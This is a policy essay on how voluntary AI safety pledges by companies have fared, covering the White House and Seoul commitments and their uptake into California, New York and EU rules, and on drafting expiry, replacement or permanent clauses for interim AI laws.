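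Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Like Article 146 of the Basic Law, this clause sets no date for the replacement and doesn't name who will draft it, so the commitments can last indefinitely. It is vaguer than Article 146 because it doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides when they overlap enough. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law already cover some of the same issues. A company could argue that these laws have released it from part of its pledge, and its critics could reply that only a federal rule would do so.

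The main difference between the Basic Law and voluntary AI commitments is that nothing obliges companies to keep the commitments. Courts and ministries had to apply the Basic Law from 1949 onwards, so it stayed in force without a new decision. A company that has promised to test its models must find the staff and money again for each new model. If nobody there does so, the testing stops, even though the wording of the pledge has not changed.

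The Biden administration openly presented the pledges as interim measures. The July text called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and Fortune (2023) reported that they were meant to address risks during a longer push for legislation in Congress. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

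In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the revocation did not undo the companies' pledges. These interim commitments therefore outlasted the binding order that was supposed to build on them. The Biden administration had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it had left office.

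### How far the companies kept their word

A year after the first announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as patchy. Wang and colleagues then made the first systematic check. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, such as "Insider threat detection program". They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave each company one point for every indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

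The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%.

The scores for individual pledges varied even more. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no such products and met most of those indicators automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

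All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, a practice the researchers say market forces clearly encourage. The researchers also suspect that the July group scored higher because the pledges were closer to what those companies already did. If so, the scores partly measure existing business practices. The study does not compare the companies' behavior with what they would have done without a pledge.

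A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. The researchers treat this difficulty of verification as a flaw in the commitments, because the White House created no way of monitoring them. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show fulfilment, and suggest that signatories publish a progress report after six months. Their data end before the change of president, so they don't cover whether companies relaxed their efforts after the administration that requested the pledges left office.

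### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release, which the White House pledges did not specify. Sixteen companies signed at first, and more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, including three from China, and quotes the central promises. Each company would set its own thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

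Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. One of those three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded it in July 2026.

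It was hard to hold companies to the twelve frameworks that did appear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed them against 65 criteria, some drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored them low. They say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay independent reviewers to check their compliance, which Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to do.

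At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to give governments access to their models for testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four had not yet given the British testing institute that access by late April 2024.

### Companies rewrite their own frameworks

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, explains that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In an early comparison of the three, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the independent AI evaluator METR found that all set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were insufficient. METR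 also noted that the companies might update the policies as they learned more.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Newer versions of Google DeepMind's framework had in effect dropped the earlier pause commitments. Anthropic replaced its promise of a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on its competitors, in version 3.0 of its policy in early 2026. One of the institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

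Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Their prediction has held up well for promises to stop, but the companies have kept and lengthened the documents that contained those promises.

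Companies can at least make changes to their voluntary commitments visible. Anthropic (2023) still calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and posts each version with the changes marked, though readers have no say in them. It issued three versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

A company may still show restraint after weakening its pledge. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he could extend the six-week delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic voluntarily did something close to what it had stopped promising to do, but Amodei decides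 when the pause ends, and it applies only to releasing models, whereas the early frameworks also covered developing them.

### Legislators copy the pledge

Voluntary pledges can also become legal obligations, mainly through legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model above a very high threshold of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

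New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, follows the same model. Both laws hold a developer to its own published framework, so it can no longer let that framework lapse unnoticed, but neither prescribes what level of risk it may accept.

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these often lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. The laws can't be the only cause of this vagueness, because Stelling and colleagues found it in frameworks written before either law applied.

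The copying may have lowered the legislators' ambitions too. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 kept the requirement to publish a framework but left out those duties. In New York, the legislature's version of the RAISE Act also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the text close to SB 53.

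### A regulator accepts the pledge as proof

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the European Commission, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

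Under the AI Act, companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

This is another replacement clause, and it is stronger than Article 146 because the successor has a recognised group of authors and the Commission could have imposed common rules itself if the code had failed. However, the clause sets no date, and work on European AI standards has run well behind schedule. Meanwhile, companies are building their procedures around the code, which will give them good reason to ask for a standard that resembles it. The standard could formally replace the code while keeping almost all of its content, much as drafters of permanent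 constitutions tend to keep what is in the interim ones.

### A company prolongs its own pledge

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a police officer, Amazon announced that it would stop American police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. It hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice".

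In June 2020, Microsoft pledged not to sell facial recognition technology to American police until a national law governed it. This condition was a replacement clause, meaning the law would take the place of the pledge, but the United States still has no such law.

Amazon later described the pause more narrowly in its service terms, as covering police comparing faces in criminal investigations. In early 2024, the FBI's inclusion of Rekognition in a federal list of AI projects raised the question of what the pause still covered. Amazon maintained that it had not broken its promise. A company that extends its own pledge also interprets it, and can come to read it more narrowly without changing the wording.

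Even so, a bare promise not to sell something has lasted for years, while promises to pause AI development have not. Part of the reason must be that Amazon had less to lose than AI developers do. Only a few police forces were known to use Rekognition, and lifting the pause would have brought Amazon bad publicity. Stopping work on an advanced model would threaten an AI developer's main business.

### Preparation or delay

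In 2023, most people who welcomed the pledges also expected them to lead to law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). James Steyer, who runs the non-profit Common Sense Media, told Fortune that many technology companies do not keep voluntary pledges to act responsibly and to support strong regulation.

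The history of safety frameworks is the best evidence that voluntary pledges make legislation easier. Anthropic published a framework in September 2023, companies from several countries promised to write their own in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 two American states and the EU's code had made them part of the law or of compliance with it. Legislators did not have to invent the idea or persuade the largest companies that it was workable. Some companies now use the same approach for the next round of rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation alongside the voluntary steps the company has taken towards them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, and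 that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER bill in Congress.

The argument that voluntary pledges delay legislation relies mainly on the United States. More than three years after the first White House commitments, Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI. Instead, on 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a new accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

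Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the finished solution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump compared it to a constitution. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president continues to oppose. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He sees it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, which would make the pledge a lasting arrangement rather than a stopgap.

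The accord itself probably did not delay legislation, since Trump opposed new federal rules before he signed it and Congress was already deadlocked. But it gave opponents of a law something to cite. British officials used the Seoul commitments in a similar way in 2024. When Computer Weekly asked when the government would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

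Voluntary pledges seem to have influenced the content of AI laws more than whether legislators passed them. California, New York and the EU wanted to regulate, and much of the text of their laws came from the companies' frameworks. The US federal government did not want to regulate, and three years of pledges did not change that. This reading rests on a handful of governments, and we can't know what Congress would have done in 2023 if the companies had promised nothing.

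### Which parts survive

| Part of the pledge | Company practice | California's SB 53 | EU code (most powerful models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written safety framework | Twelve of 20 Seoul signatories by November 2025 | Publication required | Required, with a copy to the Commission |
| Security of model weights | Average score of 17% in Wang and colleagues' study | Description of the measures required | Stated level of protection required |
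| Outside checks | Promised by a few companies | Disclosure of their extent required | Outside evaluators required in most cases |
| Holding back a model that is too risky | Weakened by four leading companies | No such duty | Required, under criteria the company sets |

Promises to write and publish documents have lasted better than other voluntary commitments. They cost companies little, outsiders can check whether they have been kept, and they suit companies that want customers to know what their models can do. Legislators could also copy them into law without deciding how much risk is too much.

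Promises to hold back a dangerous model have lasted less well than other voluntary commitments. The early frameworks and the Seoul commitments contained them, but leading companies made them conditional on what competitors do, and California and New York left them out of their laws. None of the four layers in the 2026 accord requires a company to hold back a model. The main exception is the EU code, whose signatories agree not to proceed with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. But each company writes its own criteria, and a company can choose another way to comply.

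The promise that law will replace voluntary commitments has also weakened. In 2023 the companies stated that their pledges would last until regulations replaced them. The 2026 accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Five of its six corporate signatories had also accepted the 2023 commitments. Companies keep adding pledges, which lets everyone avoid saying whether the earlier ones still apply. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten more principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland.

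## How to write the ending of an interim AI rule

A company can drop a pledge whenever it wants, but a statute stays in force until its own terms or the legislature end it. The drafter of an interim AI law can set an end date, have the law expire when a successor takes effect, or leave it in force until the legislature repeals it. Each choice lowers the risk of one kind of mistake and raises the risk of another.

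### The argument for expiry

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) start from the claim that legislators who regulate a new technology early will get the details wrong. The errors then persist, because some of the people who have adapted to a statute will defend it even if it is badly designed. Mistakes in regulating a large market can also spread beyond it. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and the harm to health from the chemicals manufacturers used to meet it became clear only later.

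Their main AI example is the computing threshold. Several bills single out the most advanced models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to pass such thresholds than the legislators intended, so that a rule for extreme cases would come to apply to all cases. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a precedent. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Since officials could change the limit, part of the trouble was a poor choice of measure.

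Frazier's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* gives the example of a rule that requires truck drivers to set out warning triangles when they stop. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, and regulators have kept the rule although markings built into the truck would serve the same purpose.

An expiry clause shifts the burden of proof to a rule's supporters. Those who favor an audit requirement, for instance, would have to show by the end date that audits reduce risk. Dickinson and Frazier would combine the expiry clause with a sunrise clause, which delays a law's start until the agency can enforce it, and a review clause, which sets in advance who reviews the law, by what measures, and which findings lead to revision or repeal.

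Dickinson and Frazier are confident in expiry because they trust the law that would still apply to developers after an AI statute lapsed. They would prefer legislators to leave most AI problems to the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, under which courts already award damages for negligence, defective products and defamation. Someone who believes that damages come too late once a model has helped to build a weapon will see a serious gap after the lapse. Dickinson and Frazier also doubt that legislatures will write adaptive statutes at all, because voters reward visible action and may see restraint as neglect.

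New York's experience only partly supports the claim that statutes are hard to change once passed. The state amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, before the act began to apply. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the amendments removed a minimum training cost of $100 million and stopped covering distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones. The act had not had time to gain the defenders that Dickinson and Frazier describe. But New York replaced its own wording with California's, which fits their worry that one large state will write the rules for others.

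Supporters of a law may also have to accept an end date to get it passed. Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on the use of AI in state agencies under a last-minute deal. The law's limit on replacing state workers with AI will expire in July 2028. Supporters of the limit may have had to choose between a temporary one and none.

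### What can go wrong on the date

In 2007 the United States began to require chemical plants at high risk of terrorist attack to meet security standards. Congress let the programme lapse on 28 July 2023, even though the House had passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1 (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). Two days before the deadline, opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the bill, and the Senate went into recess. Senator Rand Paul argued that day that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. Federal auditors had found overlapping requirements in six other programmes, which gave his second point some support.

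GAO returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Chemical Security*. When the programme lapsed, it was continuously checking about 500,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist. The checks cost about $500,000 a year, and plant owners cannot make them because they have no access to the list. The government also stopped inspecting plants and lost its power to order repairs. Officials no longer hold the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. More than three years after the lapse, Congress had not restored the programme. The responsible agency never assessed how the lapse affected security, so there is good evidence that safeguards disappeared but none that more attacks followed.

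The lapse of a second American law shows how much power an end date can give one legislator. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. It expired in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only through short-term spending bills. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that both parties support a long renewal and that a House committee approved one unanimously. Paul, who now chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not accept it without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The deadline gave him leverage to seek that amendment, even though it concerns a different subject from cyberattacks.

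As with terrorism insurance, companies joined together before the renewal date to save a law that protects them, the cyber threat-sharing law. The coalition numbered 35 industry groups (DiMolfetta 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Banks and utilities were among those asking Congress to extend the law to 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The latest temporary extension expires on 11 December 2026. The lobbying was well organised, but after a year it had not produced a Senate floor vote.

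The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing. He thought the law's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and that the dispute had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. He also wants the law to cover newer threats, such as attempts to copy an AI model by training another on its answers, but each stopgap extends the 2015 wording unchanged. The end date was supposed to make Congress reconsider the ageing text, but the struggle over renewal has left no time for that.

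Evaluations do not reliably help. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier cites two counts of American agencies' reviews of their own rules. Between 2001 and 2006, nine agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. A study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, published by 2014, found that agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time, though that figure may include many trivial edits because it counts clarifications. Frazier concludes that results depend heavily on the administration in office.

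He also accepts that legislators sometimes win over opponents by promising a faithful review and then make the law permanent without one, and that a vague clause leaves companies unsure how much to spend on compliance. He proposes writing the criteria into the law and having university researchers evaluate the law against them. That could help where legislators disagree about whether a law works. It would not have persuaded Paul, because what he demanded in return for renewal had nothing to do with the law's performance.

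### The argument for rules that last

Companies can plan around a rule that has no end date. A developer that must build a testing laboratory will spend more readily if it expects to still need it in five years. But this predictability has value only if the rule is reasonably good, because companies can plan around a bad rule just as easily.

Regulators also need time to learn. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that if AI becomes a grave security problem, the federal government will have to do complicated regulatory work, and it cannot build the expertise for it in days or months. He therefore wants Congress to start early, even if the first regulator is weak, because a later administration could use the regulator's legal powers in earnest.

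Bullock's evidence is a decision the Trump administration improvised on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but he objects that the government was caught by surprise, used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A standing regulator might have had a procedure ready. The episode is stronger evidence for having a regulator than for making it permanent, since a law with a ten-year term would also have created one.

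Permanent rules offer some protection against a hostile majority, which has to repeal them openly but can simply let a temporary rule expire. But a government can also keep a law and cut the office that carries it out. The American agency responsible for the chemical industry's security has a permanent duty to support the industry, yet GAO found that the number of active staff doing this work fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The cause was staff cuts in 2025, not the earlier lapse.

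The main objection to permanence is that it protects mistakes as well as safeguards. Bullock raises it against a bill he largely admires, the draft Great American AI Act, which would create federal audits and reporting duties and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. Even with the three-year limit, he fears that if Congress blocked state laws in exchange for one federal law, the country might be left indefinitely with a framework written for the models of 2026.

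Learning also does an institution little good if it cannot change its rules. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, increasingly powerful models would have fallen below that threshold, and only a new statute could have changed it.

### A lasting rule with a named updater

LawAI's proposal for defining covered models (the models a law applies to) is meant to keep the definition stable without letting it become outdated. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California working group, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect any fixed threshold to go wrong by default. It may cover large models that have turned out to be harmless, miss small ones that have become dangerous, or both.

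They see three obstacles to regular updating and offer a remedy for each. Companies fear surprises, so the law should fix the timing and procedure of reviews and give notice of changes. Legislators fear that an agency will extend the law beyond what they intended, so a purpose clause should limit what updates can do. For example, the clause might allow updates to cover only the most advanced models, or those that substantially increase a particular risk. State agencies may lack knowledge, so the law should name a competent body to make the updates and give it data, money and experts. That body should also be able to act between reviews when necessary.

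SB 1047 contained part of this design. Its interim definition, based on the amount of computing and the $100 million cost, was to apply until 2027, when a state agency was to set new computing thresholds. If the agency had not adopted its regulation by the start of that year, the interim definition would have remained "operative until the regulation is adopted", leaving no gap in coverage. This was a replacement clause like Article 146 of the Basic Law, but it covered a single definition and specified who would write the replacement and by when.

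LawAI's comments are about updating laws and do not settle when a law should end. Combining them with a replacement clause for the whole statute gives a middle design in which the rule stays in force until a defined successor takes effect, and a named body keeps the rule's scope up to date until then.

American law limits how quickly such a body could work. According to LawAI's paper on definitions, an ordinary change to a regulation takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, and Congress can set deadlines or shorten the procedure. Congress would also need to authorise updates explicitly, because courts stopped deferring in 2024 to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress let the agency change only a number of computing operations, the agency could not respond if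 computing stopped being a good guide to risk, but an agency free to redefine everything would be making decisions that many people think belong to elected legislators, and a court might strike them down.

The middle design can also fail unnoticed. The updater may do nothing, or it may come to see the industry's problems as its own, and the successor may never be written. The West German drafters also defined a successor to the Basic Law, and it was never written.

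### The drafter's choices

In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that addresses most of the points a drafter has to settle. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Nobody could release such a model without taking part in the testing, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

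| Choice | Main options | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Default if nobody acts | The rule lapses, continues, or lapses in part | The testing programme ends |
| Length of term | From one year to ten or more | Seven years |
| Successor | No author; an agency; an elected body; with or without a deadline | Energy Secretary sends Congress a plan within 360 days and updates it yearly |
| Protections that carry over | None, or a list | None listed |
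| Evaluation | By the agency, paid auditors or outsiders; as advice or with automatic effect | By the department that runs the programme, as advice |
| Scope | Fixed, open, or open within stated limits | A new definition needs a joint resolution of Congress |

If legislators cannot agree on what to do when an interim AI rule reaches its end date, the default determines whether the rule lapses or continues. Drafters can choose the default by comparing the expected harm of losing a needed rule with the expected burden of keeping an unnecessary one. Let p be the chance that the rule is still needed. If a needed rule lapses, society bears a harm of H a year for the g years it takes to revive it, so the expected harm is p × H × g. If an unnecessary rule continues, society bears a burden of L a year for the s years it takes to repeal it, so the expected burden is (1 − p) × L × s.

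Suppose the chance p that the rule is still needed is one half, a revival takes one year and a repeal takes ten. Lapse is then the better default as long as H, the yearly harm from a gap, is less than ten times the yearly burden of a needless rule. That will be true of many disclosure duties. People who think a released model could help to kill thousands will put H far above that level, and people who think the danger remote will lower both p and H. Most of the disagreement about expiry clauses for AI is about these two numbers. The time a revival takes, g, is uncertain too, since the EU's message-scanning exemption returned after four months but the chemical security programme has not returned after three years.

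If an interim AI rule continues by default, those it burdens have to ask for a change, and AI developers are better placed to ask than the general public. This favours continuation, although the 35 industry groups waiting for the Senate show that even well-organised petitioners may not get a vote.

The drafter can also put an end date on only part of a law, so that the more burdensome provisions lapse and the less burdensome ones stay. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the whistleblower protections in the draft Great American AI Act had no end date. New York did the opposite in its law on state agencies, putting the end date on the protection for workers.

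Whichever default the drafter chooses, the text should identify exactly what expires. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill ends "the program" after seven years, but a separate section bans developers from releasing models unless they take part in the programme. A developer would argue that the ban ended too. On a literal reading, the ban would survive and nobody could release a model, because nobody could take part. A court would probably side with the developer, but a list of the expiring sections would avoid the question.

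Frazier's sample clause has a law expire after two years. A short term limits the damage from a bad rule and makes legislators revisit it while they still remember why they passed it, but it also leaves little to evaluate. If an agency needs six months to hire staff and a legislature needs six months to pass a renewal, a two-year law yields one year of evidence. California's privacy agency fell so far behind in writing its rules that a court postponed them. Starting the term when enforcement begins, rather than when the governor signs the law, avoids this problem.

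A longer term gives evaluators more evidence and companies more reason to comply properly, but more people come to depend on the rule, and the technology changes. Seven years is a long time for a definition based on computing power, so the drafter might give the institution seven years and its technical definitions one or two.

The expiry date also matters. The cybersecurity law expired on the last day of the federal fiscal year, and Congress has since attached its short renewals to spending bills, which exposes it to every fight over government funding. Drafters can just as easily choose a date in a quiet month, well away from elections and budgets.

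Drafters of an expiry clause often make no provision for what will replace the interim rule. Requiring the agency that holds the test results to send a proposal gives legislators a text to start from. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a plan from the Energy Secretary and lists what it must contain, including standards, licensing and the case for a new agency. The first plan is due after 360 days. If the department takes the full 90 days it is allowed to set up the programme, that plan would rest on at most nine months of testing, but the yearly updates can include later results.

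The bill does not require Congress to act on the plan. A drafter could guarantee a vote by a fixed date, as Congress has done for some trade agreements, so that a single committee chair could not hold the text back. Congress could still change its procedures later, so the guarantee would only make delay more visible and awkward. A body elected to write the successor would have more legitimacy than an agency, but the expense would be hard to justify for a technical licensing law.

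South Africa's negotiators agreed on a list of principles that the final constitution had to follow. An interim statute can have a short, practical equivalent, a list of the provisions that outlast it. The chemical programme's watchlist checks were cheap and the companies valued them, but they ended with the rest of the programme because no clause kept them in force. Records also need a clause. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would have to hand over code, training data and even model weights on request, and the bill has no provision for what happens to that material after the seventh year. For an AI law, the list might include confidentiality, protection for whistleblowers, the duty to keep test results, and liability for breaches committed while the law was in force.

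The argument against a long list of surviving duties is that it makes much of a temporary law permanent. Opponents who voted for an end date could fairly complain if most of the duties continued after it.

Drafters also need to consider what happens if the successor rule fails. The commentary on the draft federal bills criticises a version of the FRONTIER Act for displacing named state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review. If a court struck out the federal duties but left the displacement standing, developers would be subject to neither the federal duties nor the state laws. A sentence reviving the old rule in that event would close the gap.

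The agency that runs a programme knows it best but also has the most to lose from a bad evaluation. Auditors paid by the companies have the opposite bias. Bullock expects them to compete to cause their clients the least trouble unless a regulator licenses them and polices conflicts of interest. Academics are more independent, but they would need access to confidential tests. The agency could sensibly collect the data and have an outside body with security clearance judge it.

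An evaluator's finding is easy to ignore if it is only advice. A duty to answer it publicly within a set time makes ignoring it more embarrassing. With a trigger, a specified finding suspends or tightens the rule unless legislators object. Triggers need criteria that an evaluator can measure, and they give interest groups a reason to lobby whoever does the measuring.

**Scope at renewal.** The simplest renewal changes only the date. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) did this for the state's AI Policy Act and left changes to the disclosure duties to other legislation. A bare extension is quick and leaves little to bargain over, but it gives legislators little reason to ask whether the law works. A renewal open to other amendments lets them repair the text, but it also lets anyone attach other demands, as Paul has done. When the French parliament renewed the camera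 experiment, it extended the experiment to new places.

A middle course lets a law's scope grow within the limits of a purpose clause but requires more evidence to widen it than to narrow it. LawAI suggests something similar for open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. These models would normally be exempt, and a regulator could include them only after showing that they materially increased a specific risk, that lighter measures would not be enough and that the restriction was narrow. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill instead requires a joint resolution for any new definition, wider or narrower. This keeps control with Congress but makes the definition about as hard to change as any other federal law.

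### One licence in three versions

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the approval requirement in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Suppose a parliament passes an interim law of this kind, effective from 1 January 2028. A developer must obtain a one-year licence before releasing any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold fixed in the statute. A regulator tests the model. The versions of the law differ only in their last section.

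- Expiry clause: "This Act ceases to have effect on 31 December 2031 unless Parliament renews it."
- Replacement clause: "This Act ceases to have effect on the day a Frontier AI Act comes into force."
- Permanent with review: "The Minister shall publish an independent evaluation of this Act by 31 December 2030 and every three years thereafter."

Suppose that by late 2031 one chamber wants to extend licensing to smaller models and the other wants to limit it to military uses. If they can't agree on a successor, the expiry clause ends the law at the end of the year, even though both chambers want some form of licence. Before then, the regulator's staff start looking for other jobs in the summer, and a developer that expects to be refused a licence in October has good reason to wait until January, when it won't need one. If a developer publishes a model's weights during the gap, a revived law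 cannot recall them. Parliament might pass a three-month stopgap instead, but then the same negotiation starts again in March.

Under the replacement clause, the licence continues and developers notice no change. But a law passed as a stopgap may still be in force in 2045 with its 2028 threshold. The permanent version gives the same protection without breaking a promise, since nobody said it would be temporary.

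The risk would appear overstated if, by 2030, the regulator had tested 60 models and refused none, and similar models had been on sale for two years in countries without licences and had caused no serious harm. The comparison with other countries is needed because a clean record at home might mean only that licensing works.

The expiry clause works best because opponents only have to hold their votes to block renewal, while supporters have to explain what the licence is for. It can still fail if the largest developers come to like a procedure that their smaller rivals can't afford, and lobby for renewal.

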